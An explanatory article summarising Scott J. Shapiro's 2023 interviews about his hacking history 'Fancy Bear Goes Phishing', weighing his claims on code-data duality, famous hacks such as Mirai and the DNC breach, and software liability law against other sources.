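# Scott J. Shapiro's interviews on hacking and law

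## What are these interviews, and what argument do they share?

Scott J. Shapiro, a professor of law and philosophy at Yale University, published *Fancy Bear Goes Phishing*, a history of computer hacking, in May 2023. He then discussed the book on at least nine podcasts, on the radio, at a launch event in New York and in written interviews. In most of these conversations, he argues that nobody can build a computer that is safe from every attack, so people who want better security should spend less effort looking for a final technical fix and more on the rules that guide those who write, sell and use software.

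### From coding to law and back

Shapiro's ninth-grade classroom had a TRS-80, an early home computer, and his parents bought him an Apple II. He told the physicist Sean Carroll in *Scott Shapiro on the Technology and Philosophy of Hacking* that he was soon "coding all the time". He studied computer science at Columbia University, although FSU Law's *A Conversation with Scott Shapiro on Cyber Espionage*, a Florida State University event page, lists his Columbia degrees as philosophy. He also ran a small database company. According to Tanium's *Best New (Cyber) Read*, a written interview on a security vendor's blog, he coded for ten years and published in the journal *Theoretical Computer Science*. He then went to law school and did a doctorate, and he dropped computing.

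Shapiro returned to the subject because of *The Internationalists* (2017), a history he wrote with his Yale colleague Oona Hathaway of how war, once a lawful way for states to enforce their rights, became illegal except in self-defence. Readers kept asking about cyberwar, and he had no answer. He found the field almost impenetrable, which bothered him, given his training. He told Nabiha Syed in *Living in a World of Cyber Threats and God Bots* (2023) that the existing books were compliance manuals, doomsday warnings or texts for advanced hackers. He spent seven years writing a different kind of book.

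With a grant from the Hewlett Foundation, Shapiro, Hathaway and the cryptographer Joan Feigenbaum taught an early course on the subject, The Law and Technology of Cyber Conflict, to a class of half law students and half computer science undergraduates. Shapiro told the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum that it was "the worst class I had ever taught". Law and computer science are both technical, so at any moment half the students were bored and the other half confused. He then taught hacking, law and philosophy as separate courses, and he describes the book as a combination of all of them.

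Shapiro and Sean O'Brien, founder of the Privacy Lab at Yale Law School, taught a public version of the hacking course for Lawfare, a website on national security law. When it began in the fall of 2022, only Lawfare's paying supporters could watch. *Hacking and Cybersecurity* (O'Brien, Shapiro and Wittes, 2023) opened the recordings to everyone on 23 May 2023. Shapiro told Syed that the twelve sessions assume no prior knowledge, and that he wants students to understand the adversary, not become one.

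### The appearances and what survives of them

Shapiro's interview on the Lawfare Podcast came out the same day, about an hour after the first class. Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor and co-founder of Lawfare, interviewed him. In *The Dark History of the Information Age*, Patja, Goldsmith and Shapiro (2023) say the two discussed how Shapiro's old obsession with computers and recent work in international law led to the book. They also list lessons from its five hacks, including the limits of technology, the importance of the human side of security, and the reasons not to panic. The episode runs just over an hour, according to Lawfare's podcast listing, *The Dark History of the Information Age* (2023). Lawfare publishes transcripts for only some podcasts, and this episode's page has none, so Shapiro's exact wording has to come from other interviews, mainly those with Carroll and IEEE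 Spectrum, which have full transcripts.

Several other podcast episodes are available as audio with a short description: How To Academy's *The Dark Art of Hacking* (2023), Why Is This Happening?'s *Decoding The Information Age with Scott Shapiro* (2023), Booked Up's *Fancy Bear Goes Phishing* (2023) and *Hacker Movies with Scott Shapiro*, from Lawfare's show Chatter. The Chatter episode covers films from *WarGames* to *Die Hard 2*. It is undated, but Lawfare's *Latest in Podcasts and Multimedia* lists it beside programmes from about late June 2023.

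The date of his appearance on The Cyberlaw Podcast is also inferred, because the hosts discussed the White House executive order on AI as that week's news, and President Biden signed it on 30 October 2023. Marshall's *Author Scott J. Shapiro explains the role of ‘upcode’ in famous hacks* is a lightly edited text of his interview on Random but Memorable, the podcast of the password-manager company 1Password. The show notes, *Fancy Bear Grunge Nostalgia with Scott J. Shapiro*, link to an essay Shapiro published in *The New York Times* on 23 May, so the episode cannot be earlier than that. The radio station KPFA published only a note introducing him as a guest.

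| Date | Appearance and interviewer | Surviving record |
|---|---|---|
| 23 May 2023 | The Lawfare Podcast, Jack Goldsmith | Audio, description |
| 29 May 2023 | Mindscape, Sean Carroll | Audio, full transcript |
| 27 June 2023 | How To Academy | Audio, description |
| About late June 2023 | Chatter, from Lawfare, Shane Harris | Audio, description, list of films |
| 4 July 2023 | Why Is This Happening?, Chris Hayes | Audio, description |
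| 16 July 2023 | Booked Up, Jen Taub | Audio, description |
| 7 October 2023 | The Markup, Nabiha Syed | Written interview |
| About 1 November 2023 | The Cyberlaw Podcast, Stewart Baker | Audio, description |
| 28 November 2023 | FSU Law event in New York, Richard Harper | Organiser's summary |
| Undated, 23 May 2023 or later | 1Password's Random but Memorable, Matt Davey | Audio, edited text |
| Undated, about 2023 | IEEE Spectrum's Fixing the Future, David Schneider | Audio, full transcript |
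| Undated, about 2023 | Tanium's blog | Written interview |
| Undated | KPFA radio | Guest note |

### What counts as hacking

Shapiro told Carroll that hacking is an activity that attempts to defeat a security control, meaning something that exists to keep people out, such as a username and password. If you leave your computer open and a colleague reads your email, the colleague has not hacked you, because no control stood in the way. It would have been hacking if the colleague had first picked the lock on your office door. A stranger who tricks you into sending your password has also hacked you, even without writing any code.

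This definition of hacking is narrower than snooping or access without permission, and Shapiro applies it even in an awkward case. Robert Morris Jr., the graduate student who released a famous self-copying program in 1988, launched it from someone else's account at MIT. Shapiro points out that because the account had no password, Morris did not hack the MIT computer.

Because the definition includes deception, it covers both a con man on the telephone and a malicious program. Shapiro also sorts malicious programs by whom or what they trick. A virus has to trick a person into running it, for example by clicking on a link. A worm tricks the operating system or a network protocol instead, so it can spread across a network without human help.

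### Duality

The philosophical part of the argument starts with the mathematician Alan Turing, who in 1936 described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of rules. Building on work by the logician Kurt Gödel, Turing showed that one can turn any such table into a number. He also showed that a single "universal" machine can read that number and then act as the machine it describes. If the universal machine U receives the number m of some machine M and an input x, it produces whatever M would produce from x, which can be written as U(m, x) = M(x). The number m is a set of instructions and x is the material to work on, but on the tape both are strings of symbols.

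Everyday computing depends on this. The programmers of ENIAC, an electronic computer of the 1940s, had to reconfigure its hardware for each new job. A laptop loads a new program the way it loads a photograph, so Shapiro owns one laptop rather than, as he put it to Carroll, 87.

Shapiro uses the term "duality" to mean that instructions and data share the same symbols. The eight bits 01000001 can stand for the number 65, the letter A or, on a 32-bit Intel processor, an instruction to add one to a stored value. Their meaning depends on what the machine is doing when it reaches them.

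A hacker exploits this by sending an instruction where the machine expects data. For example, a shop's website might have a box for the customer's name, which the software pastes into a database command such as "find the orders of ____". Where a customer would type just "Smith", an attacker adds a punctuation mark that ends the command, then a new command to list every customer's card number. If the software doesn't check the text before pasting it in, the database carries out both commands. Programmers call this SQL injection, after the language they use to write the commands.

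### Computers as physical things

Turing's machine is also a physical mechanism, which computes by making marks, erasing them and moving along a tape. Shapiro sees this as a second source of weakness, because physical processes leave traces. Security specialists call an attack that uses these traces a side-channel attack. Shapiro compares it to a polygraph, which, if it works, infers a person's thoughts from heart rate and sweat. In one of his examples, a smartphone shifts slightly with each tap, and software that reads its motion sensor can work out the passcode.

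In his summary of *Fancy Bear Goes Phishing* for the Next Big Idea Club, Shapiro extends the point to people. Brains are physical too, and thinking takes time and energy, so people use shortcuts, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called heuristics. Phishing exploits these shortcuts. Shapiro uses "metacode" for the philosophical principles that govern all computation, such as the physical nature of computing, and says weaknesses at this level are impossible to patch.

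Shapiro made the argument in his book before making it in the interviews. The contents list of the Spanish edition, *Fancy Bear se va de phishing*, shows that the second chapter has sections on code and data, their ambiguity, and code hidden in data.

### Does it follow that every computer is hackable?

In his interview with Carroll, Shapiro concludes, "You cannot make computers that are unhackable." He calls this part of the fabric of the universe and says no amount of money, time or effort will change it.

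Turing's universality result means that a general-purpose computer *can* treat data as instructions, but not that every program running on one must do so whenever a stranger asks. A correctly written program that reads two numbers of limited length and prints their sum will do nothing else, whatever numbers it receives, even though it runs on a universal computer. The shop can protect itself in a similar way by sending the command and the customer's name to the database separately, so that the database never treats the name as part of the command. Engineers have also proved mathematically that certain programs, including a small operating-system kernel called seL4, meet their specifications. Such proofs depend on the specification being right and the hardware working as assumed, but Turing's work does not rule them out.

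A different result in the same 1936 paper would support Shapiro's argument better. Turing showed that there are problems no computer can solve, so no scanner can correctly sort all possible programs into safe and harmful. Suppose a scanner S labels every program either "safe" or "harmful". An attacker can write a program P that runs S on P itself, then does harm if the label is "safe" and nothing if it is "harmful". Either way, the label is wrong. (Fred Cohen made this argument about computer viruses in the 1980s.) Shapiro mentions Turing's limit to Carroll with great admiration, but he does not base his argument about hacking on it. The limit would not prove his conclusion anyway, since a cautious owner can refuse every program that is not on an approved list, though this also excludes a lot of harmless software.

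The physical argument has a similar gap. Any real computer takes time to run a program and gives off heat, but that doesn't mean an attacker can get close enough to measure either, or recover a secret from the measurements.

So the conclusion is a looser philosophical claim, and probably a good forecast about the computers people buy. A general-purpose computer has to accept new programs from somebody who can make mistakes or be tricked, and no scanner will catch every bad program. Given this and the size of modern software, it is hard to imagine a commercial laptop that nobody could ever break into. But this is a judgement about people and engineering as much as about computation. *Is Computer Security Possible?* (2017), a post on a blog about the theory of computing, still raised the question 81 years after Turing's paper.

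His practical advice relies on much weaker claims than the strong one. In the Next Big Idea Club summary, he concludes that security involves trade-offs and has no final solution. In the text that Marshall published, he told 1Password's podcast that a hackable device will not necessarily be hacked, because an attacker needs a reason to bother.

### Upcode, downcode and solutionism

To explain what people should repair if no technical fix is final, Shapiro uses two terms based on the position of the hands on a keyboard. *Downcode* is all the computer code below the fingertips, including the operating system, applications and network protocols. *Upcode* is everything above the fingertips that guides what people do, including habits, social norms, professional ethics, company policies, contracts and laws. He sometimes includes human psychology in upcode as well, which makes the term very broad,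 since a mental shortcut is not a rule that a legislature or a company can rewrite.

Upcode affects downcode because it sets the incentives for the people who write programs. Shapiro argues that the mistakes that matter come before a hacker finds a flaw in a program, in the rules that let companies write careless code at little cost to themselves. Among other changes, he wants the law to make software makers pay for the harm their insecure products cause.

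Shapiro calls the opposite view *solutionism*, a term he takes from the social critic Evgeny Morozov for the belief that every social problem has a technological fix. His usual example, which he attributes to *Wired UK*, is the claim that anyone who wants to help Africa can find an app for it. He thinks the security industry, which constantly promises a next-generation firewall, is especially prone to solutionism. The book's conclusion is titled "The Death of Solutionism", and he told IEEE Spectrum that cybersecurity is primarily a political problem. He doesn't expect better rules to end the contest between attackers and defenders either, because attackers adapt to rules too. The aim, as he summarizes it, is to slow the game down so that defenders win most of the time.

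The evidence for all this comes from the book's five hacks:

- **The Morris worm (1988).** Robert Morris Jr., a first-year graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program as an experiment and crashed computers across the early internet.
- **The Bulgarian virus writers (early 1990s).** A programmer known only as Dark Avenger built a tool that scrambled a virus each time it copied itself, so that antivirus software could not recognise it.
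- **Paris Hilton's phone (2005).** A 16-year-old got into the celebrity's T-Mobile account, and her private photographs ended up on the internet.
- **The Democratic National Committee (2016).** Fancy Bear, a hacking unit of Russian military intelligence, broke into the committee's network and leaked its emails during the presidential election.
- **The Mirai botnet (2016).** Three young men fighting over the market for Minecraft game servers took over huge numbers of cameras and video recorders, and in October of that year an attack using Mirai cut many Americans off from popular websites.

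Shapiro chose these cases because they interested him and had some mystery in them, and he warned 1Password's listeners against drawing too much from any pattern. The warning deserves some weight, because in the same interview he claims that a flaw in the downcode *always* has a flaw in the upcode behind it. Five stories can illustrate that claim but can't establish it. The argument that software will never be perfect doesn't help either, since software might still be the cheapest thing to improve. The case for starting with people and rules therefore depends on what went wrong in each hack and what would have stopped it.

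## Why does Shapiro say security fails through people and rules more than through code?

Shapiro gave Carroll two reasons for starting with upcode, the rules and habits that guide people. The first is that laws, markets and company targets reward programmers for writing careful or careless code, so better incentives improve the code. The second is that upcode also determines who gets the passwords and other data the code relies on, so better rules about access help even if the code is already flawless. For example, an operating system can check passwords perfectly and still let in a thief who phones the IT department and gets someone to read out the password.

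### Paris Hilton's phone

The 2005 theft of Hilton's photographs involved both. As Shapiro tells it, 16-year-old Cameron LaCroix knew from an advertisement that Hilton was a T-Mobile customer. She had a Sidekick, a phone that stored its owner's pictures and contacts on the company's servers. LaCroix called a T-Mobile office in California, said he was from corporate headquarters and asked for the username and password to its system. The manager gave them to him, and he looked up Hilton's number.

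LaCroix still had to get into Hilton's account. T-Mobile's website assumed that anyone registering from a Sidekick was the customer whose number they typed in. LaCroix set his computer's browser to identify itself as a Sidekick's, entered Hilton's number and got all her data. Shapiro blames the phone call on T-Mobile's policies about credentials, and the weak website on the company's hurry to win market share.

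Much of this story was already public, although Shapiro told Carroll that nobody knew it until he tracked LaCroix down just before the book went to press. Three months after the theft, *Paris Hilton Hack Started With Old-Fashioned Con* (Krebs, 2005) described the phone call, based on an unnamed young hacker's account, and reported a flaw in T-Mobile's tool for resetting passwords. In Krebs's version, which differs from Shapiro's, a group carried out the theft, a sales representative gave away the login, and the hackers used a real Sidekick. Shapiro adds a named culprit and the browser trick.

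The order of events in Krebs's account complicates the idea that people matter more than code. The group had already used the website flaw to get into friends' Sidekick accounts. To get into a celebrity's account, they needed only the phone number, which they got by calling the shop. A more suspicious employee might have stopped them that day, but they could perhaps have found the number elsewhere, whereas repairing the website would have protected every Sidekick owner from this method. Shapiro can reply that T-Mobile left the flaw in place because nothing pushed the company to look for it. That may well be true, but the flaw that needed repair was still in the code.

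The problem with access lasted much longer. Seventeen years after the Hilton theft, members of the hacking gang LAPSUS$ repeatedly targeted T-Mobile employees, according to messages published by the security news site Krebs on Security (2022). The gang wanted the company's internal tools, which would let it move a customer's phone number to another device and intercept login codes sent by text.

### Default passwords and Mirai

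Paras Jha, who created the Mirai botnet with two others, started by attacking his own university. According to Shapiro, Jha was a first-year student at Rutgers who wanted a place on an advanced computing course, so he flooded the registration website with traffic until nobody could use it, then signed up when it came back. He attacked again to avoid a calculus exam. He also had a firm that sold protection against such attacks, and each time he knocked Rutgers offline, he made the rival firm it had hired look useless. Shapiro compares this to a mob protection racket.

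Mirai worked because manufacturers sold cameras and video recorders with passwords such as "admin" or "123", and printed them in manuals that anyone could find through Google. The program tried these passwords on one device after another and took over those it got into. Shapiro sees this as a failure of access. The login check worked as designed, but the manufacturer had in effect given everyone the password. He also told 1Password's podcast, in the text that Marshall published, that many owners could not change the password at all, and that manufacturers had little incentive to let them until California passed a law on the matter.

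In the same interview he says that three teenagers "took down the internet in October 2016". They wrote Mirai, but other people used it in that attack. Jha posted the code online at the end of September, and others quickly built their own botnets with it. On 21 October one of these botnets caused the outage by attacking Dyn, a company that translates website names into network addresses. In December 2020 the US Justice Department announced that another person, a minor in 2016, had pleaded guilty over the attack. That person and others had been trying to knock Sony's PlayStation Network offline. Shapiro's point about passwords still holds, since the copycats relied on the same weakness.

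### The slow response at the Democratic National Committee

Shapiro relies on rules most when he explains the hack of the Democratic National Committee (DNC). He told Carroll that the FBI took a year to get the DNC to focus on the Russians in its network, and that the DNC took about six months to get back to the FBI. He argues that both acted rationally under the rules they knew, even though both look incompetent.

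States spy on each other all the time, and Shapiro considers this legal under international law. "Legal" is a little strong. No treaty bans peacetime spying as such, but lawyers disagree about whether particular operations violate another state's sovereignty, and countries punish foreign spies under their own laws. Russian hackers had already got into the White House and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, so a break-in at a political party was routine news to the FBI. The FBI is also a police force as well as an intelligence agency, and its agents are allowed to lie to people. It was investigating Hillary Clinton's private email server at the time, and Shapiro thinks it almost certain that the DNC suspected the FBI of a trick to get information about her emails.

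In Shapiro's account, disaster followed because Russia changed the rules. The first Russian group in the network, Cozy Bear, kept what it stole for analysts in Moscow, but the second, Fancy Bear, published what it stole.

The official record supports him on espionage. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*, officials at first took the breach for traditional spying, and hardly any had considered that Russia might publish what it stole. The intrusion did not surprise the White House cybersecurity coordinator, who thought the FBI should deal with it. Officials had already blamed Russia for an earlier leak, though, when a recording of a private call between two American diplomats appeared on YouTube in 2014.

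The evidence for the DNC's suspicions is more mixed. CyberScoop's *Final Senate Intel report details remarkable contact between Trump campaign, Russian spies* reports the Senate Intelligence Committee's finding that the Clinton investigation made the DNC hesitant to engage with the FBI. But Yared Tamene, the IT contractor who took the FBI's calls from September 2015, gave more mundane reasons. In a memo quoted in *The Perfect Weapon* (Lipton, Sanger and Shane, 2016), he wrote that he could not tell whether the first call was a prank, and that he did not return calls in October because he had nothing to report. The DNC's chairwoman and its chief executive both told the reporters that nobody had passed on the early warnings, so the leadership cannot have ignored the FBI that autumn out of fear for Clinton. That fear may have mattered later, when the FBI asked for email logs in April 2016 and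 Tamene called in the lawyers, but the FBI still got the logs in about ten days.

Tamene's sworn testimony, in the House Intelligence Committee's *Interview of Yared Tamene Wolde-Yohannes* (2017), gives a larger role to technology and missing information. He said he took the warning seriously but had little to search for:

- In September 2015 the FBI agent described a type of web traffic but gave no dates or times.
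- In February 2016 the agent handed him strips of paper with the times of suspicious traffic, but the addresses were redacted. Tamene's team searched the logs and found nothing.
- The FBI then listed phishing emails sent to DNC staff. The spam filter had blocked nearly all of them, and the one recipient Tamene remembered getting through to had deleted the message unopened.
- On 28 April his team noticed somebody opening several users' password vaults. This was Fancy Bear, whereas the FBI had been warning him about Cozy Bear.

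The DNC then hired the security company CrowdStrike, whose tools revealed the extent of both intrusions within days. Tamene could not say whether the DNC's own tools would ever have found Cozy Bear. Better detection software, or an FBI agent willing to share a full web address, might have ended the intrusion months earlier, regardless of how anyone felt about Clinton's emails.

He also understood that the FBI's information in September was only about a month old. If so, the bureau told the DNC fairly promptly, and the long delay was in getting anyone senior to act.

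"Rational" is too generous to the FBI here. According to CyberScoop, the Senate committee concluded that the FBI "could have, and should have" escalated its warnings much sooner, and that it had no formal process for doing so. Shawn Henry of CrowdStrike, who once led the FBI's cyber division, told Lipton and colleagues he was baffled that no agent had visited an office half a mile away. The Associated Press' *FBI deviated from its policy on alerting hacking victims* reports that FBI policy was to consider notifying victims even when this might interfere with another investigation. The bureau apparently did not follow that policy for the more than 500 people in the United States whose Gmail accounts Fancy Bear attacked. The missing rule on escalation supports Shapiro's argument, because it is bad upcode. But he also told Carroll that everyone was following the upcode, and the FBI seems to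 have broken its own policy on notifying victims.

### Podesta's email and better logins

A separate phishing attack targeted John Podesta, the chairman of Clinton's campaign. On 19 March 2016 he received a message that appeared to come from Google and told him to change his password. An aide asked the campaign's technical staff about it, and Charles Delavan replied that it was "a legitimate email". Delavan later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". Shapiro believes him, because the staff had been seeing such messages for weeks. Delavan's reply, which WikiLeaks later published, also gave Google's real password-change address and advised turning on two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity after the password. Somebody clicked the link in the phishing email instead, and the Russians got about 60,000 messages.

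Shapiro sees this as a human vulnerability. Prospect's review *The age of the hack* (2023) shows that his book makes the same argument about Billy Rinehart, a campaign worker who gave away his password at four in the morning in a Hawaiian hotel. The book attributes his click partly to loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains.

But most of the tired, busy people who worked for Clinton did not have their email hacked. According to a speaker in Russia Matters' *Russian Cyber Operations*, the attackers tried 128 private accounts within the campaign and broke into only two, because only those two people had not turned on two-factor authentication. Some of the others may have ignored the attackers' emails, but this is still strong evidence that an ordinary technical measure made most of the difference.

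It is less clear whether the campaign required two-factor login. Shapiro told Carroll that the campaign had excellent security, including two-factor login and signs on the bathroom mirrors comparing passwords to toothbrushes. Prospect calls the campaign a soft target that did not require two-factor login. Both could be partly right if the campaign protected its own accounts but left people to secure their private Gmail themselves.

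Login technology has since improved. An attacker can steal a code sent by text, because a fooled user will type it into a fake page. A security key or passkey removes this weakness in three steps:

1. When you register with a website, your device creates two linked numbers. It keeps one secret and gives the other to the site.
2. When you log in, the site sends a random challenge, and your device signs it with the secret number.
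3. The browser ties the signature to the web address you are actually visiting, so a fake Google page cannot get a signature that the real Google would accept.

In 2022 phishers sent similar text messages to employees of two technology companies, Twilio and Cloudflare. Some employees at both companies typed in their passwords, but the attackers got into only Twilio's systems because Cloudflare required security keys.

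This is close to a technical fix for the trick that caught Podesta, and Shapiro gives it too little weight. When his host on 1Password's podcast mentioned passkeys, he replied that lawyers and technologists should design combined fixes. In support of his view, managers at Cloudflare had to decide to require the keys, and a caller can still persuade an employee to approve a new device, a method that Krebs on Security reports LAPSUS$ often used. But Cloudflare's rule was worth making only because the technology worked.

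### Who becomes a hacker, and can anyone divert them?

Shapiro calls 1980s Bulgaria the Silicon Valley of the Eastern bloc. It trained excellent engineers but had too few jobs for them, so young men wrote viruses for fun. Shapiro told Carroll that much cybercrime is a response to underemployment in less developed technology economies. This seems plausible for Bulgaria but does not fit his American cases well, because LaCroix was a teenager who wanted to be famous and Jha ran a business.

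Status is the motive Shapiro stresses most. He said the biggest social surprise of his research was that hackers are not loners. They are nearly all boys or young men, often awkward in person, and they badly want their peers online to admire their work. He learned some of this firsthand when one of the groups involved with Mirai visited his class at Yale with the FBI agent who had caught them. He thinks Mirai's authors published their code partly because coders want to know what other coders think of it. Jha gave a more calculating reason in his plea agreement. With the code public, he could deny having written it if the police found it on his computer.

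Shapiro's remedy is to offer young hackers the same status legally. He told IEEE Spectrum that boys often begin with cheats for computer games, then move on to small hacks and later to serious crime. He wants programmes like those in Britain and the Netherlands, which steer young offenders towards security work through mentoring and "capture the flag" contests, where players break into practice systems. His favourite example is the sentence for Mirai's three creators, whom a court ordered to do 2,500 hours of community service helping the FBI. Shapiro's book also recommends such programmes, according to James Voorhees, a cyber analyst who reviewed it for the *Washington Independent Review of Books*. In the interviews, Shapiro added that the three had nearly finished their hours.

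Three offenders who did well can't show that diversion works, especially since many young hackers may stop anyway. Sarah Gordon, who got to know virus writers in the 1990s, thought most of them were immature and would probably grow out of it. If she was right, a programme that did nothing would still seem to succeed, so researchers need to compare participants with similar offenders who did not take part. Early Dutch research on Hack_Right, a programme for young first offenders, mostly examined how staff delivered it to a small number of people, so it can't show whether the programme works.

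There is better evidence for warning adverts, which are cheaper. Ben Collier and colleagues at Cambridge found in 2019 that attacks by services that knock websites offline for a fee stopped growing in Britain while the National Crime Agency ran search adverts warning that these attacks were illegal, but kept growing in the United States. This supports the broader idea that young offenders respond to something other than prison, but it is weak evidence about mentoring because the finding concerns warnings.

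LaCroix is a harder case for everybody. He was detained as a juvenile, kept hacking, and in 2014 received a four-year federal prison sentence.

### How worried should an ordinary person be?

Shapiro thinks most people should worry less than the security industry wants them to. He told Syed that cybercrime is "a high-volume, low-margin business". Criminals send huge numbers of messages and spend little time on difficult targets. They want your card number or the use of your laptop. He told Tanium that they don't want to watch you make dinner through your webcam. So you only need to be a harder target than the next person. He recommends two-factor authentication, a password manager, reasonably prompt updates, and not opening links or attachments from strangers.

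Journalists, human rights activists, politicians and senior executives may be targeted individually, and Shapiro says they should assume they are and get expert help.

The advice is sensible, but some parts are better than others. Avoiding strangers' links would not have saved Podesta or Rinehart, because the emails they received seemed to come from Google, but two-factor authentication probably would have. It is also hard to know which group you are in. Rinehart, a former regional field director, might not have expected Russian military intelligence to target him. The economics could also change if AI lets attackers write a convincing message for each victim with little effort.

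Some losses are also beyond the victims' control. Shapiro pointed out to Syed that people with credit records could do nothing to keep their data out of the 2017 breach at Equifax, a credit-reporting company.

### Espionage and cyberwar

Shapiro doesn't expect any rule to end spying between governments. He told IEEE Spectrum that the United States spies more than any other country, and that it is probably good for states to know each other's military intentions. But he thinks agreements can reduce the theft of business secrets. China and the United States made one under President Obama, after Chinese hackers had taken the designs of the F-35 fighter, and in his view it worked decently until President Trump's trade war.

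He is also sceptical about cyberwar. A country like the United States runs so many different systems, versions and network set-ups that an attacker would struggle to hit them all at once. Cyberattacks are also bad at destroying things and holding territory. When Russia wanted to conquer Ukraine in 2022, it sent tanks and bombs. Shapiro calls cyberattacks "weapons of the weak", after James Scott's book about peasants in a Malaysian rice village (Shapiro says Indonesia) who resisted their landlords in small, covert ways because open revolt was too dangerous. In the same way, North Korea or Iran can hurt a stronger country without provoking a war.

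Shapiro asked why Russia would "burn exploits", meaning use up its secret ways into computers, when it had bombs. The war in Ukraine has mostly supported his view of the relative damage, since missiles and artillery have done far more harm than hacking, but Russia has used both. About an hour before the invasion, its hackers disabled modems on Viasat, a satellite network that Ukraine's military used. In October 2022 they caused a power cut in Ukraine at about the same time as a wave of missile strikes. In December 2023 an attack on Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, cut off some 24 million customers. One possible reason for using both is that missiles are scarce too, and an attack on communications can help the troops.

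Voorhees mainly criticises Shapiro's book for leaving the most damaging attacks out of its argument about cyberwar, and the interviews don't fill the gap. One is Stuxnet, the program that wrecked Iranian nuclear centrifuges around 2010. The United States and Israel, which were much stronger than their target, reportedly built it. Shapiro himself says that Russia had also been hacking Ukraine, a weaker neighbour, for years before the invasion. Hacking therefore looks more like a weapon for states, weak or strong, that want to avoid open war.

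Voorhees also mentions NotPetya, which is a problem for the argument from variety. In 2017 Russian military hackers hid this program in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it spread to companies worldwide, including the shipping giant Maersk. The White House later put the damage at about $10 billion. The victims had very different networks, but they all ran Windows and were connected, directly or through a partner, to a user of the accounting software. The SolarWinds hack of 2020 also spread through one supplier, whose compromised update reached an estimated 18,000 customers, according to Prospect. Neither attack brought down a country, so Shapiro may still be right that a cyber-apocalypse is unlikely. But variety protects a country less than he suggests when so many organisations buy from the same few suppliers.

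## Who should be legally responsible when insecure code is hacked?

Someone who falls off a faulty ladder can sue the company that made it. In IEEE Spectrum's *Fixing the Future*, David Schneider asked Shapiro why the victim of faulty software has nobody to sue, even though software can do much more damage.

Shapiro gave two reasons. The first is the economic loss rule, which in the United States and other English-speaking countries generally prevents you from recovering purely financial losses from someone who was merely careless. Bad software usually causes only financial losses, rather than physical injuries like those a bad ladder can cause. The second reason is political. Americans worry that regulating a new technology will stifle innovation, and Shapiro says they treated cars the same way until the 1960s, when Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* showed how dangerous cars were and the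 country got seat belts.

The history of cars supports government rules for software at least as much as it supports the lawsuits Shapiro wants victims to be able to bring. Victims of defective cars could already sue before Nader's campaign. In 1916, New York's highest court let a man sue Buick over a collapsed wheel, even though he had bought the car from a dealer. Nader's campaign added federal safety standards, which manufacturers had to meet before anyone got hurt.

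### What the economic loss rule blocks

The rule depends on the kind of harm and applies to other products as well as software. A house painter who loses a week's work because a ladder snapped while nobody was on it generally can't sue the manufacturer for negligence either. When bad code physically injures someone, the victim can sue. *Software Torts and Software Contracts* (Musser 2025), a New York University law review article, cites lawsuits that courts allowed over a heart monitor that burned a patient's heart and a truck that stalled in an intersection.

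Courts justify the rule differently for strangers and for customers. A careless mistake can cost huge numbers of strangers money, and unlimited liability for those losses could bankrupt almost any company. Customers have a contract with the seller, so judges expect them to negotiate over who pays if the product fails. The argument about customers is weak for ordinary software users, who can only click "agree" to the seller's terms.

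Shapiro told Schneider that American courts generally don't award economic damages for negligent or reckless software. This is roughly right for software makers but too broad for the law as a whole. Victims can recover financial losses for fraud, breach of contract and professional malpractice, and the rule varies by state. After hackers stole card data from the retailer Target, a federal judge compared the rule in eleven states and found that in six it did not, on its face, bar the customers' claims.

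He also leaves out software licences. Pell and Dempsey (2024), in *Jim Dempsey on Standards for Software Liability*, explain that American sales law implies a promise of basic quality in every sale of goods, but lets the seller cancel it with words such as "as is". Software companies almost always cancel it, and it may not apply to them anyway, because they usually license their products instead of selling them. Courts threw out similar disclaimers for physical products, according to Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work*, but they still enforce them for software.

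Legislators would therefore have to override the licence as well as abolish the economic loss rule, because the licence alone would still block a customer's claim.

### Would companies improve without being forced?

"Companies do only what they are forced to do," Shapiro told Syed. He thinks data breaches have become so common that they no longer seriously damage companies' reputations, and that companies can get away with offering victims two years of free credit monitoring. Syed cites an IBM survey that supports this view, in which 57 percent of breached organisations passed the costs on to consumers, while 51 percent increased their spending on security.

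Taken literally, his claim is too strong. Half of those organisations did spend more, and Shapiro himself said that companies tightened security after the attacks of 11 September 2001 because norms had changed. But the company that wrote the flawed code often does pay little. In 2023 criminals used a flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program made by Progress Software, to steal data on tens of millions of people. Dark Reading's *Software Security* reported in 2024 that Progress faced a class action but had so far avoided liability for its customers' losses. It also reported that Progress planned to claim its full $15 million of cyber-insurance.

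Shapiro also told Syed that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, can punish a company for misleading people about security but has little power over poor security itself. This understates the agency's powers, which also cover "unfair" practices. In 2015 a federal appeals court let the FTC use that power against the hotel chain Wyndham, whose poor security had exposed guests' card details. Still, Musser describes the FTC's cases as sporadic and its authority as contested, and the cases don't compensate the victims.

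Shapiro wants companies to be liable for negligence, which he told Tanium would lead them to direct their employees to code differently. So he welcomed the National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023, in which the Biden White House called for legislation to make companies liable for insecure software and to stop those with market power from using contracts to avoid that liability. The White House also proposed legal protection (a "safe harbour") for companies that follow good development practices. Shapiro called this "a major deal" because it would reward companies for building securely instead of endlessly patching. But the administration needed Congress to create this liability, and Shapiro joked in the same interview that Congress no longer seemed to exist.

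### California's password law

Shapiro's best example of a small legal change is a California law on connected devices that took effect in January 2020. He told 1Password's podcast, according to the text Marshall published, that the law required users to change the default password or take other precautions. He said this "essentially eliminated the problem, at least in the United States", because manufacturers would not build separate products for a market as large as California.

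In fact the law places the duty on manufacturers. Under section 1798.91.04 of the California Civil Code, they must equip each device with security features suited to what it does and the information it handles. If people can log in from outside the local network, the manufacturer can meet this duty in either of two ways:

- It gives every device a different password.
- It makes the user create a new password, or some other means of logging in, before using the device for the first time.

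This correction helps Shapiro's argument, since one manufacturer can fix a million cameras more reliably than a million owners can.

Two large botnets are evidence against his claim about the results. In September 2024 the FBI announced that it had disrupted a botnet of more than 260,000 routers, cameras and other devices, about half of them in the United States. A Chinese company ran it using a version of Mirai's published code. In October 2025 Brian Krebs reported that another botnet, Aisuru, drew most of its power from devices on American networks such as AT&T, Comcast and Verizon. That month it produced an attack of nearly 30 trillion bits a second, more than 20 times the estimated size of the 2016 attack on Dyn.

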